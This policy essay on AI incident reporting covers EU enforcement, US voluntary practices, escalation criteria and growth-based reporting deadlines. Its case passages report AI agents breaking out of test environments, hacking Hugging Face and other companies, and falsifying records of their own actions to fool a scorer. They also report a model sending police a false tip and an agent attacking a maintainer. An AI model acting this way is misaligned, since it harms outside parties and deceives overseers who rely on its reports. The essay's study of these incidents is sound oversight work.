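By the end of November 2026, no break-out had clearly met the state definitions, according to Fischer and Presta. The deception clause comes closest to being met, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions. But they did this to fool an automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as subverting the developer's controls.

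OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the four listed results. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it.

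In other cases, companies were slow to report a break-out. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then reported it by email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

In another case, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company detected it in late September and reported it in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have covered only the time between detection and report. A failure that doubled every week from July would have grown several hundredfold before it was discovered.

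### The EU inquiry so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The questions cover the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

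The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing to open them in December or January and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

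The inquiry could make companies prepare better, but it is too slow to stop a failure that grows within days. The Commission was still assessing replies almost five months after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

### Voluntary US practices that do not wait for harm

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Their central term, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

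Under that definition, OpenAI's agents would probably have caused a control incident in May, when some used the package service to reach the internet, weeks before others attacked Hugging Face. The practices also cover near misses, or events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They set up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days after the July outage with the cause still in place, so strengthening controls first might have prevented the attack.

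However, companies can ignore voluntary practices, and the definition excludes actions that an outsider mainly caused, for instance through a prompt injection. A malicious prompt that spread from one assistant to the next would fall outside it, even with a reproduction number well above 1. The White House's Super Intelligence Force takes a broader view that includes breaches and jailbreaks. It has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in mid-October it put an official in charge of designing the process.

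### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases. It has eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
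4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that exists elsewhere?

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, for an international response | State-backed hacking with Claude; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data |
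| Alert, to share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a future school shooter |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. The results are less certain for harm that builds up. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok and chatbot cases met the severity criterion once they grouped the incidents, but that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm. Both escalations therefore relied on judgement. The test also had no independent answer key, so it shows where rules are hard to apply but gives no error rate.

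Comparing the procedure with existing rules, Gomez and colleagues found four design patterns that cause rules to miss cases:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its model's weights leak but never learn what the thieves do with them.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** Many small events can share a cause and add up to a large one.
- **Using thresholds that are hard to test or too high.** To apply the EU's fundamental-rights clause, a developer must first work out what would breach each relevant obligation. SB 53's $1 billion is clear, but leaves out moderately serious incidents.
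- **Treating a lasting condition as an event.** About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, with no single incident to report.

The first two problems matter most for compounding failures, which start small and may consist of many separate thefts or break-ins. The third criterion avoids the first problem. Under it, the Hugging Face attack would probably have been escalated as soon as OpenAI realised it had lost control of the agents.

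### Escalating when the rate changes

For lasting conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. Banks accept a normal level of losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on categories, so that they all count the same thing. They would then have to monitor continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, before anyone could set a normal level and decide how large a change requires a report.

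The rate should usually be per user, so that higher sales alone don't trigger a report. The 500,000 people in the OpenAI example are about 0.07% of the company's weekly users.

A rate trigger works badly when a growing failure is hidden among many ordinary cases. Suppose banks record about 1,000 frauds a week, give or take 100. A failure that adds one fraud in its first week and doubles every week stays within normal variation until the eighth week, when it adds 128. The first case stands out when the normal level is close to zero, as with agents that hold keys to another company's servers.

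### Two precedents from health and finance

The International Health Regulations include a short list of diseases, among them smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that spread between people, for which countries must always notify the World Health Organization when a case appears. Authorities don't have to wait for a certain number of cases or find out whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

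This works because experts assessed the danger of spread in advance. If cases double every three days, waiting for 100 of them would delay the response by about 20 days. A similar list for AI could include model weights leaving a company, agents starting copies outside their authorised environment, and a stolen key that gives access to another. It would still miss kinds of growth nobody had thought of, such as a purchasing agent's budget growing under its company's own rules.

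The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms. Its rules provide measurable thresholds for computer incidents:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a cost of more than €100,000

A firm must also add up incidents that share a root cause, so several small failures can together become reportable. The doubling theft would cross a €100,000 threshold on its first day, about ten weeks before it would cross a $1 billion threshold.

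A rule that grouped events by root cause might have given OpenAI's staff a reason to treat the warning signs of May, June and early July as one growing problem.

But a total does not show whether incidents are getting larger. Suppose five incidents affect 21,700 clients each, while another five affect 3,500, 7,000, 14,000, 28,000 and 56,000. Both series total 108,500 and pass the 100,000 threshold at the fifth incident. If the patterns continue, the sixth incident affects 21,700 clients in the first series and 112,000 in the second.

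### What a growth-based trigger would need

To catch the second series, a rule would have to require repeated counts of whatever is growing. Suppose staff count what an agent holds every C days and must report within D days of a count that shows growth. A failure that starts just after one count can go unseen until the next, so by the time the report arrives it may have multiplied by

2^((C + D)/T)

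where T is the doubling time. To keep it from doubling before then, C + D must be less than T. The table shows the growth during the deadline alone, ignoring any ceiling.

| Deadline | Doubling every 12 hours | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 72 hours | 64-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 15 days | About a billionfold | About 180-fold | 4.4-fold |

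If a failure doubles every week, measuring its size every two days and reporting it within four days would be fast enough. If it doubles every 12 hours, even a 24-hour reporting deadline is too slow, so software would have to cut off the agent's access before anyone files a report.

Nobody knows the doubling time at the start, and distinguishing steady growth from accelerating growth takes at least three counts. A rule could therefore set a maximum deadline of 24 hours, shorten it if the counts show faster growth, and require an immediate report when there is direct evidence of a loop, such as even one stolen key that led to another. A single case of smallpox likewise requires an immediate report.

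The rule also needs a default for missing data, or a company that never measures growth would never have to report it. The rule could presume growth until the company shows otherwise, but only when an agent has gained something it can use outside its authorised environment. A broader presumption would flag almost every incident.

### False alarms and reasons not to count

Small counts often double by chance. Suppose a company's agents average three independent, unauthorised break-ins a week, and the company must report any week with six or more. It would send about four false alarms a year. Requiring two such weeks in a row would cut this to about one every three years, but a failure that doubled every week would be twice as large by the time the company reported it.

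Counting also takes staff time. A company could reduce this work by starting the counts only after an agent has gained something usable, and by sending a short alert before a full report. Sending four short alerts a year is worthwhile if one of them catches a compounding failure.

The harder problem is that those who can see a failure early may prefer not to look for it. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers see most early signs but have the least institutional incentive to report them. Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help a regulator or someone suing the company. The EU tries to reduce companies' fear of this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) say that New York's RAISE Act still gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less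 burdensome to file.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries and found that reporting systems rarely both encourage learning and punish failures, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reports. The US aviation regulator therefore has NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. This works for near misses, but when a failure is still growing, someone must also have the power to stop it. A rule could meet both needs by protecting companies that report promptly from fines for what they disclose, while penalising companies that don't count their failures.

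Reporting should not depend on developers alone, because they cannot see what happens to open-weight models that other people run. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys AI. Hugging Face itself detected the July intrusion into its systems. But cloud providers and victims may each see only a few stolen keys or rented servers. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that finding patterns across companies requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Without them, each organisation could report a small, steady problem while the combined total doubled every week.
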